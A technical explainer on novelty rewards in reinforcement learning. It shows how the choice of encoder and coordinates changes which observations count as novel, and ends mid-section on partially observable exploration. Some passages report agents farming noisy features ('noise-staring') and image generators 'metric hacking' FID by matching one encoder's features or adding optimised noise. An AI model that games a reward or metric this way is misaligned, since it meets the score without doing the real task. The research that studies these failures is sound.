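# How the choice of representation shapes what counts as novel in learned embedding spaces

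## How an embedding becomes a novelty reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A designer normally sets the reward to fit a task, using points in a game, for example, or the distance left between a robot's gripper and a cup. Novelty-based exploration methods add a reward whenever the agent comes across an observation unlike its past experience. To measure how different the observation is, they often compare embeddings instead of the observations themselves. An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers φ(x) that an encoder, usually a neural network, computes from an observation x. Two observations with the same embedding count as the same, however different they are in the world, so the choice of encoder determines what the agent can find new.

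Agents are given novelty rewards because, in many tasks, the designer's reward is so rare that an agent acting at random never finds it and so has nothing to learn from. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) reported in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most published agents had average scores close to zero in the game and left most of the first level's 24 rooms unexplored. With a novelty reward added, their agent learned to get through 15 of those rooms within 50 million frames.

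Researchers call the self-paid part *intrinsic reward* and the task's part *extrinsic reward*. The usual way to combine them, according to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, is a weighted sum:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{int} + \beta\, r_{ext}$$

Either weight can be zero. With β = 0, the agent has no task, and its behavior comes entirely from the intrinsic term. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran such agents in 54 standard environments and found that in many of the games, agents pursuing intrinsic reward also scored points. This may be partly because game designers tend to put points where players will see something new.

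### Why agents do not compare raw observations

In a world with a few hundred distinct states, an agent can count its visits to each state and treat low counts as a sign of novelty. This fails with camera images, because the same image almost never occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues write that the visit count of a state in a large domain is "almost always zero". *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera captures trees moving outside the window, a clock and a television, which make each frame unique even though they are irrelevant to the robot's chores.

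If every frame is new, every frame earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere in particular. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) makes this point about large state spaces in general. Even one irrelevant number in the observation can cause the problem. Henaff and colleagues tested NovelD, an exploration method with a counting term, on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon-crawling tasks whose observations include a clock that ticks up at each step. NovelD failed completely with the clock in the observation. When they had it count only the agent's position, it solved a task with a chain of rooms that it had failed before.

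Measuring distances between images instead of looking for exact repeats does not help much. A lamp turning on changes every pixel, while a key vanishing from a table changes only a handful. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, note that distance in pixel space does not capture similarity of meaning. Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, add that backgrounds and randomness can make up much of a novelty score computed on raw observations. An encoder addresses this by merging observations that differ only in ways somebody considers unimportant, so that a new observation can count as a repeat of an earlier one. Aubret and colleagues use a definition of novelty from the psychological literature that already relies on representations, in which an observation is novel when memory holds no representation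 close enough to it.

### One frame, from camera to behaviour

The running example is a small invented room with a floor of 100 cells. A drawer against one wall is either open or closed. A screen on another wall shows one of 1,000 patterns and changes by itself at every step. The room therefore has 100 × 2 × 1,000 = 200,000 states.

Suppose the agent is in cell 37 and has just opened the drawer, the screen shows pattern 612, and the camera records frame x. If the encoder outputs only position, φ(x) is "cell 37". A frame from the same cell with the drawer closed and pattern 80 on the screen would have the same embedding. Every later step uses only the embedding, so none can distinguish the two frames.

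The agent then compares the new embedding with its memory, which may be a table of counters, a list of stored embeddings, or the weights of a network trained on past experience. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023) describes RECODE, which combines the first two. RECODE stores a limited number of points in embedding space, each with a counter. It adds up the counters of the points near the new embedding, giving closer points more weight, and uses the total N as a soft visit count. The novelty score is roughly 1/√N. RECODE then usually moves the nearest point slightly towards the new embedding and adds one to that point's counter, but an embedding far from every stored point has some chance of becoming a new point.

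How far back the memory reaches matters a good deal. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, used the same encoder in every run to count positions in a maze of rooms with lava for walls. Counts kept over all of training gave a near-perfect average reward of 0.99 when the map never changed, but 0.00 when every episode brought a new map, because positions the agent had visited on an old map no longer counted as new on the next one. Counts that restarted each episode gave 0.87 on the changing maps.

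To turn the novelty score into a reward, designers multiply it by a weight. They usually rescale it too, because distances in an embedding can grow or shrink during training. Saade and colleagues, for example, divide by a running estimate of the standard deviation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a score scaled using only the current batch of episodes will magnify tiny differences between near-identical episodes, so it keeps ranking them even as the agent's coverage shrinks.

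Finally, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. The agent returns to whatever scored as new, which raises the counts there and lowers the reward until another place offers more. If the encoder changes during training, the scores of old observations change too, so the algorithm of Tao and colleagues recomputes the intrinsic reward of every stored step after each round of encoder training. If the frame in which the drawer opened was the agent's 25th in cell 37, the reward was 1/√25 = 0.2, the same as the agent would have got for standing there and doing nothing.

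### Four families of score

*Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) gives the current rule of thumb for choosing a score, which is to use inverse visit counts in discrete spaces and prediction errors or entropy estimates in continuous ones. Most of what follows falls into four families.

**Visit counts.** Let n(φ(x)) be the number of times the agent has met this embedding, the present visit included. Then

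$$r_{int} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(\phi(x))}}$$

often with a constant in front. The square root comes from statistics: uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state. When the embedding is continuous, something has to chop it into countable pieces first. Tang and colleagues multiply by a random matrix and keep only the signs, which gives a string of k bits; more bits mean finer pieces and fewer accidental mergers.

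Bellemare and colleagues avoid the chopping with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that assigns each observation a probability ρ, show it the observation once more, and read off the new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If a plain table has recorded a state 3 times in 100 steps, then ρ = 3/100 and ρ′ = 4/101, and the formula gives back exactly 3. The gain comes with models that generalise, where a frame the agent has never met can still have a count above zero because it resembles familiar ones. Such a model does the encoder's job without a separate encoder. (Conventions differ on whether the present visit counts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) writes N for earlier visits only, so its reward is 1/√(N+1), which comes to the same thing.)

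**Distance to the nearest neighbours.** The agent stores past embeddings, finds the k closest to the new one, z₁ to z_k, and takes the average distance:

$$r_{int} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert \phi(x) - z_i \rVert$$

Tao and colleagues use this form. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) raise the distances to the power of the embedding's dimension, average them, add a constant and take the logarithm. The total over many observations then estimates entropy, a measure of how widely experience spreads. This rewards their agent for spreading its experience evenly over the embedding space, which may not mean spreading it evenly over the world.

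Counts and neighbour distances both estimate the density of past experience in the embedding space. A count divided by the total number of visits is the share of experience that fell in one piece of the space. The distance to the k-th nearest past point is larger where points are sparse.

**Error in predicting the next embedding.** Here a second network, the forward model, takes the current embedding and the agent's action and outputs a guess φ̂ at the embedding that comes next. The reward is the size of the miss:

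$$r_{int} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where η is a scaling constant. This is the formula of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, who compute it on inverse dynamics features, meaning features that a network learns by guessing which action led from one observation to the next. The memory sits in the forward model's weights. Familiar situations become predictable and stop paying, provided they are predictable at all. A close relative, random network distillation, drops the action and has one network imitate the output of another network with fixed random weights on the same observation; the imitation is poor on observations unlike those in training.

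**The elliptical bonus.** The last family keeps a running record, a matrix Σ, of the directions in which past embeddings have pointed:

$$r_{int} = \phi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\phi(x), \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}$$

The small term λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, only keeps Σ invertible. With two-dimensional embeddings, λ = 1, and 99 past observations all equal to (1, 0), another (1, 0) scores 1/100, while (0, 1), a direction not seen before, scores 1. The bonus is called elliptical because one can draw an ellipse around the past points, long in the familiar directions and short in the rest. If each state's embedding has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the bonus is about 1/n, as Henaff and colleagues showed in 2022, so its square root is the count reward again. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes the bonus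 on a language model's own hidden states, the internal activations behind each text it generates.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compared novelty bonuses from different families on the same embedding. It trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics, with a novelty bonus for correct solutions computed on the model's averaged hidden states. The mean score over five tests was 47.4 with the nearest-neighbour bonus and 48.1 with the square root of the elliptical bonus. Training with no novelty bonus gave 45.6, or 47.3 with four times as many steps, so little of the nearest-neighbour gain can be attributed to novelty.

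Changing the embedding can have a much larger effect than that 0.7-point difference on a maths average, and can determine whether an agent solves a task at all. When Henaff and colleagues kept NovelD but had it count the text messages that MiniHack displays instead of the agent's positions, the agent went from solving the rooms task to failing it, and from failing another task, Freeze, to solving it. The comparison is loose because the two experiments have only their logic in common.

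### The same room under two encoders

With the position-only encoder, only 100 states in the room can count as novel. An agent with a count reward visits all 100, then earns less and less reward for revisiting them, and opens the drawer only by accident. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu found a similar failure in their MiniHack experiments, in a task where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door with it. Counting positions did not solve the task, whether the counts ran over one episode or over all of training. Counting messages, including one announcing a key on the floor, did solve it, with average rewards of 0.89 and 0.97.

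If the encoder outputs only the screen pattern, an agent that never moves can collect 1,000 first-visit rewards, ten times as many as the whole floor gave under the other encoder. If the screen picks its patterns at random, the agent takes about 7,500 steps on average to see them all, and then the first-visit rewards stop. A prediction-error reward would continue after that, because the forward model cannot learn to predict the next pattern. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls the resulting behavior "noise-staring".

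Encoding everything doesn't solve the problem. If the embedding distinguishes all 200,000 states, the agent in front of the screen still sees 1,000 new states, and opening the drawer gives it another 1,000. Encoding only position and drawer, which leaves 200 states, seems about right, but choosing that encoding requires already knowing that drawers matter and screens don't.

A *blind spot* is a real difference that the embedding maps to the same or nearly the same vector, as the position encoder does with the drawer. The agent can discover the difference and receive no reward for it. The screen is an *overweighted feature*, one that moves the embedding far more than its importance warrants. Repeatedly collecting reward from such a feature without learning anything useful is *farming*. If the task also supplies extrinsic reward, that reward can draw the agent away from the screen or towards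 the drawer. With β = 0, extrinsic reward has no such influence, and one encoder produces an agent that paces the floor while the other produces one that stands and watches patterns, although neither agent was assigned a task. These are *self-directed goals*, which an agent sets itself or drifts into when it has no task. How far the representation alone determines them is an open question.

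## Why the same event scores differently in different coordinates

Both encoders in the room example discarded information, but that loss may not fully explain the agents' odd behavior. An encoder that kept everything could still score some events incorrectly, because two embeddings can carry exactly the same information, so that anyone with one could compute the other, and still rank the same two events in opposite orders of novelty.

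### Stretching an axis

Suppose an agent's only state is its position x, between 0 and 1, and the probability density of its past positions is p(x) = 2x, so it has spent more time at higher values of x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9. Positions near 0.1 are therefore nine times rarer in the agent's experience than positions near 0.9 and should earn more novelty reward.

Now let the encoder output z = f(x), where f is smooth and strictly increasing. No information disappears, because each z comes from exactly one x. A short stretch of x holds the same share of experience as the stretch of z it turns into, so if f makes the stretch wider, the experience in it spreads thinner:

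$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

This is the change-of-variables formula. For embeddings with several coordinates, it replaces the derivative with the Jacobian determinant of f, which measures how much f expands or shrinks volume around x.

If x has density 2x on [0, 1], then x = 0.1 is rarer than x = 0.9. Changing coordinates to z divides that density by the derivative of z. With z = x², the derivative is 2x, so the density is 1 everywhere and the two points look equally familiar. With z = x⁴, the derivative is 4x³, so the density is 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and about 0.62 at x = 0.9. The point that was rarer in x now has 81 times the density of the other.

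The reward is lower where stored embeddings are denser, and the density depends on the coordinate. Suppose the agent has stored 10,000 past positions, counts the number N within 0.01 of the new embedding, and receives a reward of 1/√N. In the coordinate x, it finds about 40 neighbors at x = 0.1 and 360 at x = 0.9, which gives rewards of 0.16 and 0.05. In the coordinate x⁴, it finds about 1,000 and 120 neighbors at the same positions, which gives rewards of 0.03 and 0.09. Changing only the encoder's output format would therefore send the agent toward the opposite end of the line.

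Liu and Abbeel's method rewards an agent for spreading its embeddings evenly, so the choice of coordinates determines where the agent spends its time. If x ranges from 0 to 1, an agent spread evenly over x spends half its time below x = 0.5, while one spread evenly over x⁴ spends one-sixteenth of its time there, because 0.5⁴ = 1/16.

### A perfect density does not help

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much a change of coordinates can alter a novelty score. Anomaly detection means flagging unusual inputs without labeled examples of them. The standard method is to fit a density to the data and flag the points where it is low. But density models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, do not flag pictures of house numbers as outliers. Other researchers had mostly blamed such failures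 on badly estimated densities, so Le Lan and Dinh asked what would happen if the estimate were perfect.

"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" proposes that, given unlimited data and model capacity, a verdict about what is anomalous should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. The paper supports this principle by analogy with classification. A photograph shows a cat whether the file is a bitmap, a JPEG or an encrypted copy, and a perfect classifier for one format can handle another by first converting the file back. Whether the thing in the picture is unusual should likewise not depend on the file format. Density-based methods violate the principle because densities change with the coordinates.

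For any density that is positive throughout a convex region, there is an invertible map that makes it uniform. In one dimension, the map is the cumulative distribution function, which sends each x to the share of experience below it. For the density 2x on [0, 1], that function is x², so the density is uniform in the coordinate x². In more dimensions, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement transforms each coordinate in turn by its cumulative distribution function conditional on the earlier coordinates. Every point then has density 1, so a method that identifies novelty by low density cannot rank one point as more novel than another.

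Le Lan and Dinh also show how to give every point whatever density one likes. Pick any continuous target score s that stays above some positive number, leave all coordinates but the last alone, and replace the last with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

A change of coordinates can give each point x any chosen positive density s(x). If the original density is p, the map stretches the last coordinate by p/s, which divides the density by p/s and leaves s. For example, if p(x) = 2x on (0, 1], choosing s(x) = 1/(2x²) gives the map x⁴. The same method can defeat a detector that flags low-density points. Suppose s is 0.1 inside a ball of ordinary points that holds less than half the probability, and 1 outside it. A detector with a threshold between those values flags the ordinary points in the ball and accepts everything else, including all the real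 outliers.

Some researchers had already given up on raw density for a different reason. In a standard Gaussian with many dimensions D, the density is highest at the center, yet nearly all samples lie about √D away from it, so a sample at the exact center would be very strange. Typicality tests deal with this by flagging points whose log-density is far from the average. In the uniform coordinates, however, the log-density is 0 everywhere, so it always equals the average and every point passes.

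Requiring embeddings to follow a fixed distribution, such as the standard Gaussian that many encoders aim for, does not determine the coordinates either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged. They first move to coordinates where the data are uniform and draw a disc around the midpoint between the two points. Then they rotate the disc's interior, by half a turn at the radius where the two points sit and by less and less towards the edge. The points trade places, and the data stay uniform because the rotation preserves area. Undoing the first step restores the Gaussian.

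### Are some coordinates natural?

The obvious objection is that nobody would encode position as x⁴. These maps were chosen to make a point, and proving that bad coordinates exist does not show that anyone uses them.

Le Lan and Dinh grant that practitioners rarely tamper with their inputs on purpose, but argue that ordinary pipelines apply transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. Manufacturers tuned the color response of film and sensors to a reference photograph known as the Shirley card, and software then adjusts the dynamic range and shrinks the image. Most image files store brightness raised to a power of roughly 1/2.2, which gives a power curve like x⁴, but gentler and bending the other way.

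They also built an example in plain pixel values. Nearly all of its 15,625 pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one or two are a particular dark gray. Most people would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones, but even a perfect density model would flag only the dark gray. The black shades spread over a cube of color values 10 units wide, while the whites sit in a cube 1 unit wide. The white cube has a thousandth of the volume and about a thousandth of the pixels, so white has about the same density as black.

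Even an encoder that distorts space only mildly can reverse the density ranking of two points in a high-dimensional embedding. To do so, it has to expand volume around the denser point more than around the other, by a factor larger than the ratio of their densities. In one dimension, reversing a ninefold difference means stretching space more than nine times as much around the denser point. In 100 dimensions, stretching each direction just 10% more around that point expands volume there by an extra factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Real data rarely fill every dimension of an embedding, so the effective exponent is smaller than 100.

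According to Le Lan and Dinh, the same event can score differently even when the embedding is low-dimensional, contains only relevant information and gives each meaningful variable its own axis, because one can still stretch each axis separately.

The objection now rests only on a prior assumption. A density is probability per unit of volume, and the coordinates define the unit. Calling x natural means assuming that equal steps in x are equally large differences, which data on how often the agent visited each x cannot confirm. The assumption is a good one for a robot's position on a floor, since each meter takes about the same effort to cross. For the several hundred outputs of a neural network, usually nobody has stated the assumption, let alone checked it. Le Lan and Dinh want people to state such assumptions, but do not object to relying on them.

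### What each novelty score ignores

Not every novelty score is a density, and the common ones differ in how much re-encoding they can take.

A visit count over discrete embeddings depends only on which observations share an embedding. Renaming the room's 200 combinations of position and drawer changes none of the counts, as long as different states keep different names. Le Lan and Dinh note that invertible maps don't affect methods based on the probability of whole regions for this reason, although somebody has to choose the regions. With a continuous embedding, the designer chooses them by dividing the space into bins. If x is divided into ten bins of equal width, the lowest bin in the example above holds 1% of the agent's experience and the highest 19%. If x⁴ is divided the same way, the lowest holds about 32% and the highest 5%. The counts would stay the same only if the designer moved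 the bin edges along with the points.

The elliptical bonus, with its stabilizing term λ set to zero, is unaffected by any invertible linear map: rotations, changes of unit, and mixtures of features that one can undo. If a matrix A turns φ into Aφ, it turns the record Σ into AΣAᵀ, and

$$(A\phi)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(A\phi) = \phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

In practice λ has to be positive to keep Σ invertible, but λI stays fixed when a change of coordinates transforms the embeddings and the rest of Σ. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and 99 past observations at (1, 0), the new direction (0, 1) scored 1. If the second feature is recorded in units ten times larger, the new observation becomes (0, 0.1) and its score falls to 1/100, the same as for another (1, 0). λ has little influence in directions where the agent has plenty of data, so it matters most in novel directions, where the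 agent has almost none. Nonlinear maps such as x⁴ change the bonus with or without λ, and so does adding a constant to every embedding.

Rotating, reflecting or shifting an embedding doesn't change the distances to the nearest neighbors. Multiplying the whole embedding by one number rescales all the rewards together and keeps their order, but almost any other change can alter the order. For example, if the room's encoder outputs row, column and drawer, with adjacent cells 1 apart and the drawer recorded as 0 or 1, opening the drawer moves the embedding as far as one step across the floor. Recording the drawer as 0 or 9 instead makes opening it count as much as walking from one wall to the other, even though both versions distinguish the same 200 states.

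A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. This removes the units but assumes that a feature matters more the less it has varied. If the drawer was open in 1% of past frames, its standard deviation is about 0.1, and opening it again moves the standardized embedding roughly three times as far as crossing the whole room. That might suit a designer who cares about drawers, but a light that flickers in 1% of frames would get the same boost.

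Prediction error is a squared distance in the embedding space, so it is even more sensitive to how features are scaled. Multiplying one feature by 10 multiplies its contribution to the error by 100 if the forward model's relative error on that feature stays the same.

### Ratios and information gain

Le Lan and Dinh recommend two solutions. One is to score each point by the density of the data divided by a *background* density, which describes where anomalies would fall. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian, which cancels. With a background that is uniform in x, the ratios at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.2 and 1.8. Under z = x⁴, the background density becomes about 250 at the first point and 0.34 at the second, but the ratios are still 50/250 = 0.2 and 0.62/0.34 = 1.8.

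A background uniform in x⁴ would have given 50 and 0.62 instead, in every coordinate system. Thresholding a plain density is the special case where the background is uniform in whatever coordinates the data came in. Researchers have tried less arbitrary backgrounds, such as the data distribution blurred with noise, or the distribution implied by a general-purpose file compressor. For an exploring agent, the background would have to describe what evenly spread experience looks like, which is what the designer hoped to get from the encoder.

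The other way to avoid dependence on coordinates is to use information gain, which is how much an observation changes what the agent has learned. Le Lan and Dinh cite the pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues as one exploration method whose proxy for information gain stays the same under invertible maps. The proxy is based on ρ′/ρ, the ratio of the two probabilities used to compute the pseudo-count. The Jacobian cancels in this ratio too, as long as the model itself carries over to the new coordinates.

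That condition matters because one observation should raise the probability of others, and how far it does so in a real model usually depends on their closeness in the coordinates the model receives. For a model that estimates density by counting the stored points within 0.01, ρ′/ρ is about 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of neighbors. At x = 0.1, N was 40 in one coordinate system and about 1,000 in the other. Refitting the model after re-encoding the data therefore makes information gain depend on the coordinates again. Information gain replaces an assumption about volume with one about generalization. This is arguably an improvement, because one can test how well a model generalizes on new data but can't determine the right unit of volume from the data.

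### The ugly duckling theorem

Similarity is no less arbitrary in a world of discrete states with yes-or-no properties, where stretching an axis makes no sense. This follows from a result that Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969, now known as the ugly duckling theorem.

The ugly duckling theorem assumes a finite number of objects, treats membership in every possible set of them as a property, and counts all properties equally. Combining enough basic properties with "and", "or" and "not" produces all of these properties. Under these assumptions, any two different objects agree on exactly half of all properties, so a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

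In the proof, two objects a and b agree on a set if both are in it or both are out of it. Removing a from a set that contains it, or adding a to a set that doesn't, changes whether a and b agree. This pairs each set on which they agree with one on which they disagree, so there are equally many of both. With three birds there are eight sets, and every pair of birds agrees on four.

In the room, the 200 states of position and drawer have 2²⁰⁰ such properties. The state with the agent in cell 37 and the drawer open shares half of them with the state where the agent is in cell 37 and the drawer is closed. It also shares half with the state where the agent is in cell 90 and the drawer is closed. An agent that used all these properties as its embedding would rate every unvisited state as equally novel, and would do no better than an agent that compares raw camera frames.

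No actual encoder meets the theorem's assumptions, because every encoder computes a limited number of features and weights some more than others. The theorem shows that without some selection or weighting of this kind, nothing can resemble anything else. Some weightings still serve a given purpose better than others. For example, an animal that groups tigers with other large cats will probably survive longer than one that groups them with other striped things. When an agent has no task, the designer has no such purpose to guide the choice of weighting.

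Le Lan and Dinh mention a more practical form of the problem. In text, two inputs can count as the same or different depending on how a program splits words into tokens, whether it reduces words to their dictionary forms, and even which language the text is in. These choices can therefore change how probable each input is.

### The same images under nine encoders

The encoders people use can differ enough to reverse a ranking. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) computed a diversity score for the same sets of images under nine encoders, and some of the rankings reversed between encoders.

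Their score, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. One builds a table K of similarities between all n items, with each item's similarity to itself equal to 1, finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, and computes

$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The result is 1 if all items are identical and n if no two items are at all similar. Stein and colleagues measured similarity with a linear kernel, essentially the dot product of two embeddings. With this kernel, the eigenvalues describe how evenly the embeddings spread over different directions, which the matrix Σ in the elliptical bonus also tracks.

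They compared real photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, with the output of DiT, an image generator that takes a category as input. They ran DiT with mild and strong guidance, a setting that pushes each image towards its category. The strongly guided images are visibly more alike within a category. The table gives the scores for six of the encoders, first for 50,000 images together and then averaged over individual categories of 100 images each.

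| Encoder | All images: ImageNet | DiT | Guided DiT | Per category: ImageNet | DiT | Guided DiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 88.6 | 89.0 | 129.9 | 6.04 | 5.50 | 3.25 |
| DINOv2 | 762.5 | 688.5 | 671.5 | 15.93 | 14.17 | 5.61 |
| ConvNeXt | 951.8 | 824.3 | 687.6 | 28.08 | 23.52 | 8.73 |
| CLIP | 36.6 | 27.6 | 31.9 | 13.74 | 10.17 | 5.72 |
| SwAV | 55.6 | 43.5 | 59.8 | 8.72 | 6.42 | 4.40 |
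| MAE | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The guided images score as far more diverse than real photographs when measured with features from Inception, a network trained to name ImageNet's categories. With DINOv2, which learned without labels by matching different views of the same picture, they score as the least diverse of the three sets. The unguided images score as more diverse than the guided ones with three of the nine encoders and less diverse with five. With the remaining encoder, the two scores are equal to two decimal places.

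Stein and colleagues think the overall score mostly measures differences between categories. Guidance makes each image a clearer example of its category. This makes the images within a category more alike, but it plausibly also moves the categories further apart in Inception's features. An image generator trained for novelty and scored on those features might therefore learn to produce only stereotypical images of each of the 1,000 categories.

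The per-category scores limit how much one can conclude from the reversal. Within categories, guided DiT scores as less diverse than unguided DiT with seven encoders, and the models tie to two decimals with the other two. The choice of encoder therefore no longer reverses the ranking, but it still changes the size of the difference, which is 60% with DINOv2, 41% with Inception and 1% with MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. An agent rewarded in proportion to diversity would have a strong incentive to prefer the more diverse output with DINOv2 and almost none with MAE.

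MAE's scores are also strange because they amount to little more than one effective item for 50,000 varied images. This is probably because all the embeddings share a large common component, which makes their dot products all close to 1. Subtracting the average embedding would change these scores considerably, even though it loses no information if the average is saved.

Scores for single images also depend on the encoder. Stein and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor rarity score, which is undefined for an image that falls outside the neighborhood of every reference image. Of 2,000 real ImageNet photographs, 17.8% had no score with Inception features and 7.1% had none with DINOv2. For photographs of bedrooms, the figures were 29.7% and 9.8%. No invertible map connects the two encoders' features, so the differences reflect both how each encoder weights information and which information it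 loses.

### Generators trained to match one encoder

Stein and colleagues computed their scores on finished images. An agent with a novelty reward is a harder test of the encoder, because it keeps changing its behavior to raise the score. Recent work on image generation does something similar by training generators directly on a distance between embeddings.

Generated images are usually compared with real ones by the Fréchet distance. To compute it, one fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each set and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are. With Inception features, this distance is called FID, the field's standard quality score, where lower is better. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that the best generators already have better FID scores than real photographs.

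Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, trained the same generator several times, changing only the encoder whose features it had to match. The version trained on Inception-like features reached an FID of 4.88, better than the 6.66 of a version trained on one variant of MAE features, yet its images look substantially worse. When measured in the features of CLIP, which neither version was trained on, the Fréchet distance was 78.2 for the Inception version and 25.9 for the MAE version. They call this metric hacking.

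In the same experiment, two other MAE variants beat the Inception version even on FID, with 3.84 and 3.46. Van Assel and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the training signal, since Inception-like features gave the generator more erratic targets from one small batch of images to the next. Optimizing for an encoder's features therefore does not guarantee the best score on them. The Inception version still looked better on FID than it did under any encoder it had not trained on.

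*AdvFD* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly by freezing a trained generator and learning a single pattern of noise to add to all its images, optimized only to lower FID. The score improves even though the noise is plainly visible. To address this, the paper keeps retraining an extra encoder to find differences between real and generated images that the fixed encoder misses, while the generator learns to remove them.

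*Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) argues that generators should match a diverse panel of encoders, since no better single encoder will solve the problem. *Representation Fréchet Loss* similarly proposes using several encoders for evaluation. It divides the distance under each encoder by the distance for real held-out photographs, then averages the ratios. The division corrects for each encoder's overall scale, but not for how the encoder weights its features against one another. The paper warns that the result depends on which encoders are in the panel and should not replace human evaluation.

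Another precaution is to evaluate with some encoders that were not used in training. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains with three encoders and evaluates with those three plus three held-out ones. Its headline average covers all six, so half the scores in it come from feature spaces that the generator learned to match.

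## Novelty that the embedding cannot see

A held-out encoder can detect differences that the training encoder misses. An exploring agent usually has only one encoder, so nothing corrects for the differences it misses, and the agent receives almost no novelty reward for a new situation that shares an embedding with one it knows well.

Suppose the agent with the position-only encoder has spent 100 steps in the cell next to the drawer with the drawer closed, and then opens it. A count over true states would give this new state a reward of 1. But the agent's count for the cell goes from 100 to 101, so the reward is 1/√101, or about 0.10. The agent could have earned more by walking to a less-visited cell, so the reward mildly discourages opening drawers.

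Switching to another novelty score does not help. The distance to the nearest neighbors is zero, because memory already holds many frames with this embedding. A forward model correctly predicts that pulling a drawer leaves the agent where it was, so there is no prediction error. The elliptical bonus is as low as it is for any other vector the agent has seen equally often.

### The part of entropy that earns nothing

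Let S be the true state and H its entropy, which for an agent that divides its time evenly among n states is log₂ n bits. If the number of states is finite and the encoder always gives a state the same embedding, then

$$H(S) = H(\phi(S)) + H(S \mid \phi(S))$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once one knows the embedding. The identity holds because the state determines the embedding, so learning both takes no more information than learning the state alone. One can also learn both by first learning the embedding and then the remaining information about the state, so the two amounts add up to the same total.

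An agent rewarded for spreading out its embeddings maximizes the first term on the right and gets no reward for the second. If we leave out the screen, there are 200 states. One agent spends equal time in all 100 cells and never opens the drawer. Its entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, all in the first term. Another agent covers the cells just as evenly but keeps the drawer open half the time, so its entropy is 7.64 bits, the maximum for 200 states. Both agents receive the same reward because the extra bit is in the second term.

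A large hidden term is not necessarily a fault. The screen's 1,000 patterns can add almost 10 bits to the state, and the designer wants the encoder to hide them. The drawer adds only 1 bit, but that bit is worth finding. Entropy depends on how many distinctions an encoder drops and how evenly experience is spread across them, but not on which distinctions are needed.

### When varied observations imply varied states

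Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, studied when an agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations also achieves high entropy over true states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a world in which the agent never receives the state S, only an observation X that depends on S, possibly with some randomness. The paper is about sensors, but the same mathematics applies if X is the output of an encoder.

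Randomness adds a term to the identity:

$$H(S) - H(X) = H(S \mid X) - H(X \mid S)$$

The first term on the right comes from merging, where several states produce the same observation. The second comes from noise, where one state produces several observations. Merging makes the observations look less varied than the states, and noise makes them look more varied.

The more useful of the paper's two bounds is

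$$H(S) \ge H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

which one also gets by dropping the merging term from the identity, since that term is never negative. If each state nearly always produces the same observation, high observation entropy guarantees high state entropy. A deterministic encoder has no noise term at all, so the agent's true coverage is at least as good as its embeddings suggest.

But this is only a lower bound, so it guarantees the position-only agent its 6.64 bits without determining whether the agent gets the last bit. When every state produces the same observation, the bound is zero, and Zamboni and colleagues point out that every policy is then optimal, including one that never moves.

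Their other bound uses the observation matrix O, which lists the probability of each observation in each state:

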